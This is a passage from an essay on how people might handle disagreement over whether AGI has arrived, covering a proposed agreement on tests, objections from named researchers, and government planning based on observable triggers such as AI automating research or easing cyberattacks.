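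The agreement would leave a lot unsettled. Sutton might object that a model consulting its notes hasn't learned anything because its network stays the same, but he would have to raise that before signing. Real jobs often give slow or misleading feedback, and a manager may wait a year to find out whether a decision was wise. Yann LeCun could accept a perfect score and still doubt that a language model will ever run a household robot. Tim Maudlin could still ask whether the model understands insurance. The result would bind only those who signed, as a verdict from Microsoft and OpenAI's expert panel would have. It also couldn't show whether learning an office job is central to intelligence or only one useful skill.

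### Acting without a verdict

Many decisions don't depend on the answer. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, doubts that Astra has proved AGI but thinks its abilities may already make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete. A school deciding whether to set essays as homework needs to know whether pupils can get a model to write them, which it can test in an afternoon.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* advises governments to prepare for general intelligence without first agreeing on how likely it is, as military planners do for war. Officials could choose observable triggers for revising their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself or automating more than half of AI research. Safety rules could depend on whether a model makes cyberattacks easier, and help for workers could depend on what happens to jobs.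 A sceptic and a proponent could support the same rule for different reasons.

The main objection is that a list of specific abilities may leave out the one that matters. People worry about generality because a general system could do things nobody thought to list. Triggers can also come too late. The same analysis acknowledges that if the leaders of AI companies are right about AGI arriving within one to four years, governments would have to radically compress much of their preparation, and events might overtake it entirely. Some triggers are also as hard to measure as AGI. For example, only the companies can see how much of their research is automated, and each has commercial reasons to keep the figure private.

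This objection is a good reason to include broad measures among the triggers, but it doesn't require anyone to settle what AGI means. A government could track how quickly each new model learns unfamiliar jobs, and a sudden improvement would be a warning that abilities missing from the government's list might appear soon.
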